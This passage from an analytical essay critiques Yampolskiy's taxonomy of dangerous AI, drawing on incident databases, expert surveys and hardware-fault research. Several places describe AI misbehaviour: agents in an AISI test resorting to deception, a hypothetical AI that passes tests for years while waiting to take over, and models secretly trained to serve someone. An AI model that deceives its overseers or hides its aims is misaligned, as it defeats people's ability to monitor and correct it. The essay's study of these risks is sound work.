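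A year later, Aliman and colleagues put privacy-threatening AI that authorities designed for law enforcement back under mistakes. They admit that the line between boxes a and c can blur "given different ethical perspectives". Yampolskiy co-wrote both papers, so even he doesn't seem to have had a settled rule.

Whether the censorship software is harmful depends partly on moral and political views, but those views don't affect whether the censors meant it to block those posts. Someone who considers the software dangerous should therefore classify it as "on purpose", and someone who considers it harmless has no reason to put it in the table.

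By the same reasoning, Yampolskiy is right to put military weapons in box a. An autonomous drone that kills enemy soldiers is dangerous because its makers wanted it to be, whether or not the war is just. But he also describes the AI in this box as malevolent, and in his conclusions he says it is an important problem to decide what is malevolent and what is "merely an incrementally more effective military weapon system". He doesn't solve that problem. The column requires only a deliberate cause, so it works without a solution, but a law against creating malevolent AI, which he also wants, would need one.

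A weapon can also be dangerous by mistake. If the same drone confuses an ambulance with a tank, its makers wanted it to kill, but not to kill those people. An investigator should classify that failure by its own cause, even though the drone's purpose is violence. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) puts autonomous weapons under a separate heading, the "AI race", because it focuses on the competition that leads armies to adopt them.

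Security demonstrations are also deliberate, but the people who carry them out usually want to prevent harm. Aliman and colleagues put them in the "on purpose" column, in a "research cluster" alongside several clusters of criminal and political abuse. This placement doesn't fit well with their description of the column as covering risks that malicious actors cause.

The mixture matters most in box b. Aliman and colleagues found that most of its real instances in 2020 came from researchers, though they warned that criminals might already be exploiting weaknesses unknown to the public. The researchers had shown how to fool medical AI and autonomous vehicles or poison a system after release. Most of the known cases were therefore warnings, and counting them as attacks would be misleading.

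Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably discuss the toxic molecules in their section on malicious use, since the experiment showed what a malicious person could do. But the researchers ran it as a warning and withheld the operational details. The DeepSeek attack is harder to call a demonstration, because it altered a model that other people were using. A record of the case should include both the motive and the exposure of those users, because a good motive doesn't make a demonstration safe.

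### Negligence and foreseen harm

The 2016 table doesn't ask whether the people who made a mistake could have seen it coming. Scott and Yampolskiy added this question by dividing the human role in a failure into four levels, which they call levels of agency:

- An accidental failure is one that nobody foresaw or could reasonably have foreseen.
- A negligent failure is one that nobody foresaw, although someone could, and perhaps should, have done so.
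- An intentional failure is one that someone caused deliberately but without malice, possibly while hoping for a more benign effect.
- A malicious failure is one that someone initiated in order to do harm, even if the harm turned out differently.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) gives the same list but replaces "intentional" with "innocuous". Neither word is ideal, because "intentional" seems to include malice and "innocuous" suggests that nobody got hurt.

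The scale separates the three reversed signs better than the 2016 table does. The imagined hacker is malicious, the drug researchers are intentional, and the OpenAI bug is either accidental or negligent. "Negligent" seems the better fit under the scale's definition, because slips in reorganizing code are ordinary and the team itself named a mechanism that could have caught the problem. Scott and Yampolskiy say their terms carry no legal meaning, so the classification wouldn't imply that anyone at OpenAI broke a duty.

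The finer scale is probably necessary for most recorded incidents. Williams and Yampolskiy found some malicious intent in only 8 of the 92 incidents they examined. A single "by mistake" column would combine a large share of the rest, from failures nobody could have predicted to those a routine check would have prevented.

Applying the scale takes judgment, as Scott and Yampolskiy admit. They classify Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that turned racist within hours of starting to learn from Twitter users, as accidental. That is lenient toward Microsoft, because they define an accident as something nobody could reasonably have foreseen. They classify the fatal crash of an Uber test car as negligent. The software ignored possible false alarms, because reacting to too many of them had made the ride jerky, and it treated a pedestrian as one.

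The Uber case shows a gap in the scale. If the people who tuned the software knew that a smoother ride meant a higher chance of ignoring a real pedestrian, they foresaw the danger, so the crash doesn't meet the definition of negligence. It wasn't malicious either, because they didn't want the car to hit anyone. It could count as intentional only if accepting a risk is the same as deliberately causing the failure, which would put them at the same level as the Chinese censors, who got exactly the result they wanted.

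The 2016 table has no category for recklessness, in which someone sees a risk, doesn't want the harm and goes ahead anyway. That describes a developer who releases an AI system knowing that it might do serious damage. Such a developer fits neither column well. The release is deliberate, but so is nearly every release, even of systems with undetected bugs. The harm is unwanted, but calling it a side effect of poor design leaves out that the developer knew the risk.

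Whether a danger counts as deliberate can also depend on whose intention one considers. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a research team excited to publish an AI system with biological research capabilities. The system could speed up research and save lives, but it could also help someone develop a bioweapon. They write that "recklessness can be equally dangerous" and discuss the team under malicious use, although it has no malice. A terrorist who then used the system would be acting on purpose, while the team's decision to publish it would be reckless.

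The same problem arises when thieves steal a model. Yampolskiy lists the theft of source code under "on purpose", which describes what the thief did. Hendrycks and colleagues list stolen models under organizational risks, alongside accidents and weak safety practices, because they focus on the company that failed to guard them. Both descriptions can be true, so an investigator could record each person's part separately, including what that person wanted and foresaw, instead of forcing the event into one column.

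Classifying a reckless developer's case as "by mistake" is less misleading than classifying it as "on purpose", provided that the record also includes what the developer knew. This keeps "on purpose" for people who want a system to be dangerous or want to do harm with it. But "mistake" sounds like an excuse, which is the main point of a well-known objection to this kind of division.

### Krueger's objection

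In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger argues that "accident" and "misuse" both misdescribe how AI is likely to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. He thinks that calling the catastrophe an accident absolves the people who built or deployed the system, who should have known better and in some cases almost certainly did. "Misuse" implies that someone set out to do harm and the technology did exactly what they wanted, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large personal benefit.

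He therefore considers most of the danger "structural", like climate change, because competition and other incentives push people to cut corners. He is fine with either word on its own, but he objects to dividing all the risk between them because that leaves out the reckless release he expects by default. He also worries that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers only need to be more careful and will ignore the pressures that discourage care.

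Several people replied that "accident" doesn't normally excuse anyone. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents while blaming Boeing. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, noted that the official commission on the Three Mile Island accident assigned plenty of blame. Engineers use the word this way too. Scott and Yampolskiy quote a standard definition of an accident as undesired and unplanned "but not necessarily unexpected", then knowingly depart from it. Their narrower "accidental" has the connotation Krueger dislikes, though they do offer "negligent" as an alternative.

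This part of the dispute is mostly about a word. Byrnes's better reply is that people still need some way to distinguish an AI killing everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on from an AI killing everyone as those people wanted. He finds that newcomers keep assuming he means the deliberate case, even after he has told them many times that he means the accidental one. Someone who thinks only of villains will try to keep AI away from bad people and may overlook the possibility that well-meaning people can't control it.

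Krueger answered that intentions are less clear than this suggests. Byrnes had mentioned a war in which both sides use advanced AI and all the humans die in the crossfire. Krueger said it would be odd to claim that the designers intended that outcome, although their systems were fighting as instructed. Byrnes regarded such cases as exceptions that people can usually set aside. But he agreed that "accident" and "misuse" are poor categories for existential risk, and he kept only the narrower distinction between what designers wanted an AI to do and what they never wanted it to do.

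*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020), published by AI Impacts, had already given a reason to doubt that the exceptions are rare. Grace thinks a likely route to a bad future is AI that gives some people what they want at the expense of future or distant resources they don't care about. In her closing example, a man named Bob gets a great business, and an AI with values of its own gets the future. This outcome requires both Bob's misuse and the AI's misalignment. She calls it "a natural way for the future to be destroyed in an economy".

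Rob Bensinger, who also replied to Krueger, proposed a rule for some mixed cases. If someone tries to use AI to become a dictator but fails to align it, the disaster counts as an accident, because a person's aims hardly matter once he can't achieve them. The rule works well for a secret loyalty that goes wrong. If an executive trains a model to serve him and it pursues some other goal, the people trying to stop it face an uncontrolled AI, and arresting the executive won't help. The rule works less well for Bob, because he gets what he wanted.

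Bensinger also saw a problem with calling the whole risk "recklessness". Researchers who don't feel reckless might conclude that the warning isn't about them, and the debate could shift from the properties of the AI to the psychology of its makers. This is a fair reason not to build a classification entirely around blame, but a classification can still record what developers foresaw, because test results, internal warnings and decisions to ship often provide evidence of what they knew.

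Krueger's objection applies only partly to the 2016 table. Yampolskiy includes two columns besides "on purpose" and "by mistake", so he doesn't force every case into one or the other. The table also sorts systems by how they became dangerous, which can be determined without deciding who deserves blame. But the objection does hold for a developer who knows the risk and releases the system anyway. That choice is neither an attack nor an oversight, and putting it under either heading would mislead readers about what has to change.

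## The argument that deliberately dangerous AI is the worst kind

Krueger expects most of the danger to come from people who take risks knowingly. Yampolskiy is more worried about people who want to do harm. His case for ranking malevolent AI first is partly in the text for box a and partly in the conclusions, and it amounts to this:

1. A malicious designer can give an AI every kind of unsafe feature that other systems acquire in other ways.
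2. An AI that someone makes malevolent on purpose is therefore the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against.
3. Most AI safety research deals with poor design instead.
4. Sceptics say that the supposed dangers of future AI are side effects of how people implement it and may never appear. They can't say this about an AI that someone designs to be dangerous.
5. Malevolent design is therefore the most important problem in AI safety.

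Yampolskiy thinks it is "easy to see" that malevolent AI is the most dangerous kind. But we can know what a designer could build without knowing how often anyone will build it or how capable the result will be.

### What a malicious designer can build

Almost any flaw that gets into a system by accident could also get there on purpose. A saboteur could even copy the effect of a cosmic ray by flipping the same bit. If malicious designers can reproduce every accident, then:

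worst deliberate harm ≥ worst accidental harm

The premise shows at most that deliberate design can produce an AI as bad as the worst accident could, but Yampolskiy's conclusion requires deliberate design to produce something worse.

Deliberately dangerous AI might be worse than other kinds because a designer can combine flaws that rarely occur together. OpenAI's 2019 model wrote fluent obscene text only because one bug happened to reverse the signs of both the reward and the penalty for departing from natural language. A saboteur who understood the code could have reversed both on the first attempt.

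The premise also assumes that malicious people can build whatever they like. A leading company can accidentally introduce a flaw into a model that a criminal gang could not have built. This matters because Yampolskiy himself thinks the risk grows with a system's intelligence. His argument works better for governments, employees of the leading companies and thieves who steal a finished model, because they can access the strongest systems.

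Designers' motives also limit the harm. Yampolskiy is particularly concerned about systems that are "maximally unfriendly by design", but few people want one. A fraudster needs victims with money, and a general who wants to win a war needs something to be left afterwards. An AI pursuing a badly specified goal may have no such limit. The rare designer who wants mass death still has to get the AI to carry out his plan, so the difficulty of controlling AI hinders him too.

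Yampolskiy soon reworded the premise. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), he and Spellchecker write that dangerous AI built on purpose is "just as likely to include all other types of safety problems". In other words, a malicious system will have the usual bugs and also do the harm its maker intended. This is a better argument, because if two systems are equally capable and equally buggy, the malicious one is probably more dangerous. But it still compares one system with another, and there may be many more of one kind than of the other.

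### Severity and likelihood

A less severe danger can do more harm on average if it is likelier. The numbers in this table are invented to show how:

| Route | Chance in ten years | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Accidental | 5% | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The deliberate catastrophe kills two and a half times as many people, but the accident has twice the expected harm. The deliberate catastrophe would have the greater expected harm only if its probability were above 2%. Yampolskiy gives no probabilities, so his ranking could be right or wrong depending on what they are.

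However, the most important problem to work on may be one with less expected harm. Suppose that a certain budget could halve the deliberate risk, preventing 5,000 expected deaths, but could cut the accidental risk by only a tenth, preventing 2,000, because hundreds of people are already working on it. The money should then go to the deliberate risk, even though the accidental risk is larger.

Yampolskiy's premise that most safety research deals with poor design is probably most useful as evidence that deliberately dangerous AI is neglected, which is a reason to think that extra work on it would achieve a lot. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker count hundreds of papers on how to make a safe machine but, apart from one that Yampolskiy co-wrote, none on how someone might design a malevolent one. The case for neglect has weakened since then, because AI companies now routinely filter dangerous requests.

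Yampolskiy's reply to sceptics of AI safety research, such as Richard Loosemore and Mark Waser, also proves less than he wants. He is right that "it may not turn out that way" is a poor answer to someone who is trying to make it turn out that way. If the sceptics are right about accidents, malevolent design ranks first almost by default. But Yampolskiy doesn't think they are right, and he warns against discounting coding errors and misaligned goals. If those dangers are real, malevolent design no longer ranks first by default. He directly infers from his reply only that the sceptics can't undermine AI safety as a significant part of cybersecurity.

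### Attackers adapt

Yampolskiy gives little support for his claim that malevolent AI is the hardest kind to defend against, but there is a good argument for it. Once a company repairs a bug, that bug is gone, but an attacker who is blocked looks for another way in.

An attacker also finds weaknesses that ordinary use would almost never reveal. Suppose one input in a billion makes a system fail. If users enter a million inputs at random, the chance that any of them triggers the failure is about 0.1%. An attacker who can study the system may search for that input directly, then use it repeatedly and share it.

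Experiments support this. Williams and Yampolskiy describe one in which researchers trained an AI under disturbances chosen to make it fail, rather than random ones. The researchers found failures they would have been extremely unlikely to find otherwise. Similarly, an attacker can sometimes make an image classifier misidentify a picture by changing a single pixel.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker propose that every security system eventually fails, and call this the "Fundamental Theorem of Security". They support it with a long list of failures, including forged signatures, prison escapes and hacked computers, rather than a mathematical proof. They add that cybersecurity can tolerate some successful attacks, whereas one failure of a superintelligent system might be a catastrophe with no chance of recovery. If they are right, defenders of such a system would have to stop every attack.

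There are two problems with using this to rank deliberate danger first. One is that people can be deterred, arrested or bribed, and they can run out of money, while a bug can't be stopped in any of these ways. The more important problem is that a capable AI with bad aims can adapt too. The agents in AISI's July 2026 test, for example, resorted to deception on their own. Yampolskiy himself mentions, under box h, an AI that passes every test for years while it waits to take over. Such a system would look for gaps in the safeguards much as a hacker would. The ability to adapt therefore distinguishes malicious people from ordinary software faults, but not from the kind of misaligned AI that safety researchers fear most.

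The argument is more convincing as advice to engineers. According to Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, the paper on designing malevolent AI implied that a safety mechanism isn't functional unless it can resist malevolent people. That is a sensible standard for confinement and monitoring, because a barrier that can contain a system that has a determined person helping it will probably also contain one that merely malfunctions. The standard doesn't help with a badly chosen objective, since a cancer program with the wrong goal will keep harming patients no matter how well it keeps out hackers.

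Reducing design flaws could make deliberate harm worse, because a system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a user who wants to hurt people. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment work may increase the risk of catastrophic misuse in this way. It concludes that whether this happens is an empirical question, and that the techniques may be worth using anyway. It suggests looking for methods that reduce both risks, for instance by using information about who is using which systems and how. If the trade-off is real, Yampolskiy's ranking could become more accurate as design improves.

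### How often incidents are deliberate

Early incident counts gave little evidence that deliberate harm was common. Williams and Yampolskiy found some malicious intent in eight of 92 incidents. In three of the eight, people manipulated AI into showing inappropriate content or producing hate speech. Two others involved hacking, one to fool a biometric check and one to steal cryptocurrency, and another was a fake video of a public official.

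The last two are hardly cases of human malice. In one, a video game's AI exploited a bug and overpowered the players, and in the other, Wikipedia bots fought over edits. Without them, the share falls from about 9% to 7%. Williams and Yampolskiy concluded that, if their examples were representative, most AI incidents are accidents. An early classification in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, lists only 4 of 100 incidents as "deliberate or expected", with 72 as accidents and 24 as unclear.

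Newer counts are very different. An automated classification in the AI Incident Database lists 416 of 988 incidents (42%) as intentional and 560 as unintentional, with 12 in neither class. The tracker introduced in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* has since extended this work to 1,600 incidents, and the Initiative now puts the intentional share at about half.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined three databases and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They sorted the incidents by type of risk instead of by intent, and put 3,828 (43%) under "malicious actors and misuse" and only 13% under failures and limitations of AI systems. However, some accidents belong in other categories, such as false information.

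Part of the jump comes from a change in definition. Williams and Yampolskiy looked for malice, but the newer classifications count an incident as intentional if the harm was an expected outcome of pursuing some goal. A company's knowing use of a biased system to save money could qualify. In the classification of 988 incidents, 416 were intentional but only 283 came under "malicious actors and misuse", so at least 133 intentional incidents were in other categories.

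The mix of reported incidents has also changed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and that systems for generating images, voices and video now account for about half of all reports. Most of the malicious incidents are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index as counting 149 reports in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The figure of 8 in 92 dates from before deepfakes were easy to make, so it is outdated evidence that AI harm is nearly always accidental.

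But these counts don't show much about malevolent design, which Yampolskiy ranks first. Scammers usually need only ordinary programs, so most of these cases probably belong in box b. The timing labels can't confirm this, because they record when the harm arose. They put 958 of the 988 incidents after deployment, but a program that criminals built for fraud would also do its harm after release.

### Why the counts say little about catastrophes

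The incident databases mostly contain harms that are small compared with the ones Yampolskiy worries about. We can't infer from thousands of scams whether the first AI disaster with a million deaths will be an attack or an accident.

Even if no AI catastrophe happened in the nearly eleven years that Allmendinger and colleagues cover, that wouldn't be very reassuring. If catastrophes came at random, once every three and a half years on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of having none in that period (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). The record would therefore be good evidence only against higher rates, and only if AI is no more dangerous now than it was in 2016. It would not be evidence about which cause would come first.

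The shares also depend heavily on which incidents are included. Allmendinger and colleagues could compare 1,901 of the 9,001 incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. Malicious actors and misuse made up 8% of that subset, compared with 43% of the full set, while system failures made up 30%, compared with 13%. One reason is that 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious incidents name no organization that provided or deployed the AI. Someone who studied only large listed companies would conclude that deliberate harm is much rarer than news coverage as a whole suggests.

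News coverage captures only some incidents. *The Watchtower Imperative* calls the yearly totals severe underestimates and blames commercial disincentives and high legal thresholds for reporting. This probably hides companies' own mistakes more than it hides scams, since fraud victims have good reason to complain and companies benefit from keeping quiet about dangerous bugs they catch. But successful secret sabotage wouldn't appear in the news either.

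*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) suggests that even a database that overcounts some incidents is likely to give a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. Lower bounds can show that a problem exists, but they don't support a ranking, because the harm with the smaller lower bound may have the larger true number. TIME reported in January 2026 that Simon Mylius, whose work produced the automated classifications, was helping to develop methods borrowed from disease surveillance to deal with noise in media reports. Such methods may improve estimates for common harms, but they can't supply data on events that haven't happened.

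### What experts expect

Since there are no catastrophes to count, the alternative is to ask people who study the risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts estimated the probability that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) within five years. Between rounds, they saw one another's answers and reasons and could change their own answers.

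If organizations and governments carried on as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. This category is the closest to deliberate danger because it covers people who use AI as a weapon. The experts put the chance at about 17% for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, and at 16.6% for competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems. More than a quarter of the experts also named weapons and cyberattacks among their three greatest concerns, more than chose any other risk.

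This might lend Yampolskiy's argument some support, but the lead is small. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, and the figures for the other two fall well within it. Each risk was also rated by a different group, because experts gave probabilities only for risks in their own field. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and 125 in AI with conflicting goals. The four-point gap could reflect who was in each group.

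The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Saeri and colleagues define this risk to include harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failures. The experts were therefore at least as worried about what AI will be able to do as about how it would cause harm. The categories overlap, so adding the percentages would count some disasters twice.

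The survey also bears on whether deliberately dangerous AI is the hardest kind to defend against. The experts estimated the risks a second time, assuming that organizations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The figure for weapons and cyberattacks fell by 9 points to 12%, and the figure for AI with conflicting goals fell by 8 points to 9%, so both fell by a little under half. If the experts had thought malicious people much harder to stop than misaligned AI, one would expect the two drops to differ more. Saeri and colleagues caution, though, that a risk with a higher starting figure has more room to fall, and that the experts may have imagined different safeguards.

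These are opinions about unprecedented events. Saeri and colleagues point out that their experts are not proven forecasters, that domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. The experts disagreed more about risks with no historical record, including misalignment. The survey is still better evidence on the ranking than the incident counts, because its questions are directly about catastrophes. It suggests that deliberately dangerous AI is among the worst kinds, but not clearly the worst.

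### Making malevolent AI a crime

Yampolskiy thinks that very little can prevent people from creating malevolent AI until the law makes it a crime. A specific offence would let the police act against someone building such a system before it hurt anybody. But fraud is already illegal and still makes up most of the malicious incidents in the MIT tracker. Many of the tracker's records name no provider or deployer, which suggests that investigators would often have trouble finding out whose system the culprit had used.

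The bigger problem, which Yampolskiy leaves unsolved, is how to distinguish malevolent AI from better weapons. Governments are unlikely to outlaw their own arsenals. But a law that exempts armies would not cover some of the people best able to build a very dangerous system, and his argument applies best to those same people.

A broad law could also catch the wrong people. It might apply to the drug researchers' demonstration with toxic molecules, or to Yampolskiy's own paper on how someone might construct a malevolent AI. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker defend that paper by comparing its authors to doctors who study how diseases spread. The comparison is fair, but it means that the offence would have to depend on what a person intended to do with the system, and intent is hard to prove. An offence limited to purposeful creation would also not cover developers who are merely reckless.

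Yampolskiy thinks that little could be done about boxes a and b once AI is widespread. If he is right, a law that only punishes culprits afterwards would be far too weak. It would also take controls on who can obtain the most capable systems.

### A benevolent AI in charge

The other remedy, from Bostrom and Goertzel, is that an early superintelligence might become a benevolent "singleton", a single decision-maker with no serious rival, and stop anyone from developing a malevolent AI later. Yampolskiy says this may work but is very likely to fail, because the malevolent AI might come first or the singleton might not be capable enough to prevent every attempt. He adds that wars between AIs could be extremely dangerous for humanity, so even a singleton that won might not save many people.

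Success would also be dangerous. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-driven concentration of power at 18.0%, and a singleton would be the most extreme concentration possible. A well-meaning singleton could go wrong in the same way as the overly strict AI parent in Yampolskiy's example. He also warns that a properly designed, benign system may be a significant risk simply because it is so much smarter and faster than people.

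The plan also depends on somebody knowing how to build a superintelligence that is benevolent and stays that way. Its makers would have to choose the right goals, avoid bugs and keep the system from rewriting itself into something worse. Yampolskiy ranks those problems below malevolent design, but anyone who wants a singleton as a defence against malicious people would have to solve them first.

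## Danger from a system's surroundings

An AI can also become dangerous because of its surroundings, without malice or a mistake by its makers. Yampolskiy's "environment" column covers these cases, with ready-made AI in box e and hardware faults in box f.

### Ready-made AI

Yampolskiy thinks people will most likely design or evolve any advanced AI directly, but he lists some stranger ways to get one. Astronomers searching for extraterrestrial intelligence might receive a signal containing a complete program, which might not be friendly to humans. Researchers might upload the mind of a nonhuman animal. Someone might write a compiler that turns DNA into instructions a computer can run, try it on inactive "junk" DNA and unexpectedly produce an AI. A computer might also search the space of possible minds, at random or by Levin search.

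Levin search, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin described in 1973, tries every possible program but gives shorter ones more time. In round k, the computer runs every program of up to k bits, giving a program of l bits 2^(k−l) steps, and tests whether the result solves the problem. Each extra bit halves a program's running time in that round. If a program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, the search finds it after roughly 2^l · t steps. A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps would take one or two billion steps to find, and every ten extra bits multiply the work by about a thousand. An intelligent program would probably be so long that the search would never reach it in practice.

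The person running the search writes only the test. If the test is whether a program can prove theorems, the search returns the first program that can, whatever else that program tends to do.

"Surroundings" is an odd word for these examples, because an extraterrestrial program would be the AI itself, not part of its surroundings. The examples resemble the cosmic ray in box f because no human put the dangerous property there, since nobody wrote the DNA or aimed the ray. The description has to specify humans because extraterrestrials might have written their program deliberately, even to conquer whoever ran it.

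This reading partly explains why Yampolskiy puts an uploaded animal in box e but an uploaded person in box c. The person's greed and envy are human flaws, and the people who chose him could have vetted him. The explanation is only partial because researchers who upload a wolf without considering its temperament make much the same mistake as those who fail to vet a person.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody writes the billions of numbers in a modern language model either. Training finds them automatically. If authorship meant writing the program line by line, nearly every current model would belong in this column. But developers choose the training data and objectives and correct the results, so they have much more influence than someone who runs a Levin search with a single test. The column makes sense only where humans had almost no influence on the dangerous property.

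### A model from a stranger

A company that downloads a model from a developer it can't vet is in a similar position to the astronomers. It has what Yampolskiy calls "a complete package from some unknown source", so his wording suggests that this case belongs in box e.

But somebody built the model, and the case belongs in box a if the developer secretly trained it to serve a foreign government, or in box c if a flaw got in by accident. The company's ignorance didn't cause the flaw. If ignorance counted as a cause, the same flaw would have two different causes when two hospitals downloaded the model and only one of them knew the developer.

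Until someone investigates, the cause should be recorded as unknown, but the 2016 table has no such category. "Environment" would be a poor substitute because it suggests that there is no culprit to look for. Box e is more useful for describing the recipient's situation than for identifying a cause. Whether a program was sent by an unknown person or by extraterrestrials, the sensible precautions are to isolate it, test it and limit what it can reach, and a hospital that skips them makes a mistake of its own.

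### The friendly bit

Computers store data as bits, each a 0 or a 1, and a cosmic ray or a manufacturing defect occasionally flips one. Yampolskiy compares this to a mutation in a living organism. He imagines a system that a single flag bit keeps friendly. That bit is very unlikely to flip, but he thinks people should address the possibility.

Such a flag would be an unusual design. A language model's behavior depends on billions of stored numbers, or weights, and no single bit is responsible for its friendliness. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one random bit per run in three open models while the models answered questions, solved mathematical problems and wrote code. Averaged across the models, accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points on any task. Later layers often corrected errors from early ones, but errors in the last three or four layers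 did more damage. One model sometimes switched from English to Chinese. These tests didn't look for hostility, but they suggest that a typical bit controls very little.

Some bits matter much more than others. In a common 16-bit format, eight bits hold an exponent, which sets the number's scale. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, give the effect of changing exponent bit j from 0 to 1:

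new size = old size · 2^(2^j)

Flipping the lowest exponent bit (j = 0) from 0 to 1 doubles the number. Flipping the highest (j = 7) from 0 to 1 multiplies it by 2^128, which would turn a weight of 0.01 into more than 10^36. A number that large is likely to break the model rather than make it scheme. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that flipping specially chosen bits made small models hostile, but it also ruined their accuracy, and random flips did not make them hostile.

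A chance fault could more easily make a system hostile but still competent if a single stored value controlled the whole system. Computers usually store a number's sign in one bit, so a cosmic ray could in principle reverse a reward during training, as a programmer's mistake did at OpenAI. That mistake also caused a second reversal, without which the model would probably write gibberish. A setting that turns safety filters on or off is also similar to Yampolskiy's flag.

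Designers can protect such values fairly easily. As Xia and colleagues point out, storage systems commonly use error-correcting codes, which add spare bits that let the machine detect and repair changes. A designer could also keep three copies of the flag and use the majority value. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping, the chance that at least two flip is about 3 · (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. Making an AI's friendliness depend on one unprotected bit is arguably a design mistake that the cosmic ray only exposes, which would put the case in box c.

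### Silent errors in data centers

Manufacturing defects now look like a much bigger problem than cosmic rays. Engineers call it "silent data corruption" when a chip computes a wrong result and gives no sign of it. Meta (2025) reports about one such fault per thousand devices, whereas the industry had reduced bit flips like those caused by cosmic rays to about one per million. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) points out that radiation may become more important again if companies put data centers in space.

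Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate a similar rate at Google, around 1,000 chips per million. They also added checks to training jobs on AI chips they knew were defective, and found a median of about one wrong output per 1,100 hours of checking.

At those rates, a training run on 16,000 chips, about as many as Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, would include 16 bad chips and suffer an error roughly every three days. Reported figures are lower, which is unsurprising because companies remove bad chips when they find them and many errors have no obvious effect. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites six interruptions that Meta blamed on silent corruption in 54 days of Llama 3 training, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two for its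 Gemini models.

Ma and colleagues trained identical models on 15 faulty machines and on healthy ones. The faulty machines' errors distorted the update to the model by at most about 5% in any single training step. On most of the faulty machines, fine-tuned models performed about as well as those from healthy machines. On a few, however, the training error suddenly spiked, which in some cases completely corrupted the model.

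Hardware faults during training belong in box e, although Yampolskiy mentions hardware only in box f. The chip defect that causes them may be older or newer than the model. *SDCs in the Wild*, a ByteDance study of 23 defective chips, reports that some chips leave the factory defective and others become defective with age. On one of Google's platforms, tests run before the machines were deployed caught only 12% of the defective ones.

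The resulting errors often look very different from a single flipped bit. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in a data center chip and found that about half of the corrupted values became zero. Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip errors involved only one bit.

The damage documented in this research is mainly to a model's competence. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) lists incoherent output, drift in meaning and abrupt failure. An incompetent system can still be dangerous, for example if it misreads medical scans, and Meta warns that corrupted results can bypass privacy and integrity policies. Most of the research measures accuracy and training progress, so it can't rule out that a fault might also change a model's aims.

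People may also bear more responsibility for a manufacturing defect than for a cosmic ray. Nobody designs the defect, and Mitra and colleagues distinguish it from a design bug. But they say chipmakers often consider it impractical to test each chip for more than several minutes. A manufacturer that knows how many defective chips pass its tests has accepted a risk, much like a reckless developer.

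People can also flip bits deliberately. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers find GPU vulnerability with ‘catastrophic’ effects* describes an attack on a graphics chip's memory in which flipping one bit could cut an AI model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. If a criminal used this attack on a hospital's imaging system, the case would belong in box b, even if a cosmic ray could have flipped the same bit.

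Nvidia suggested turning on error correction, which slows AI work by up to 10%. This helps against both radiation and attackers, though after an attack in a cloud data center, the suspects may include other customers who share the chip.

### Pressure from competitors and institutions

The column's examples are all physical things or programs, but a developer's surroundings also include competitors, customers, managers and laws. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (*Thinking About Risks From AI*, 2019) argue that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents draws attention to the last step before the harm. People then look for a malicious user to stop or a careless engineer to train. In many situations, changing one person's behavior would leave the risk about the same, because the incentives would remain. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than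 what set it off.

AI can itself create such pressures. Suppose it helps one country track another's nuclear missile submarines. Both countries might then feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if neither wants war. War could start without malice or malfunction, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that the fighting might not involve AI.

Existing pressures can also make AI systems less safe. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the fatal Uber crash, which Scott and Yampolskiy attribute to negligence. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that the car detected the victim in time to stop, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an overly sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. More or better engineers might have helped,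 but they would have faced the same pressures.

Regulators can sometimes relieve such pressure within a country, but this is harder between countries because they have no common authority over them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage in speed.

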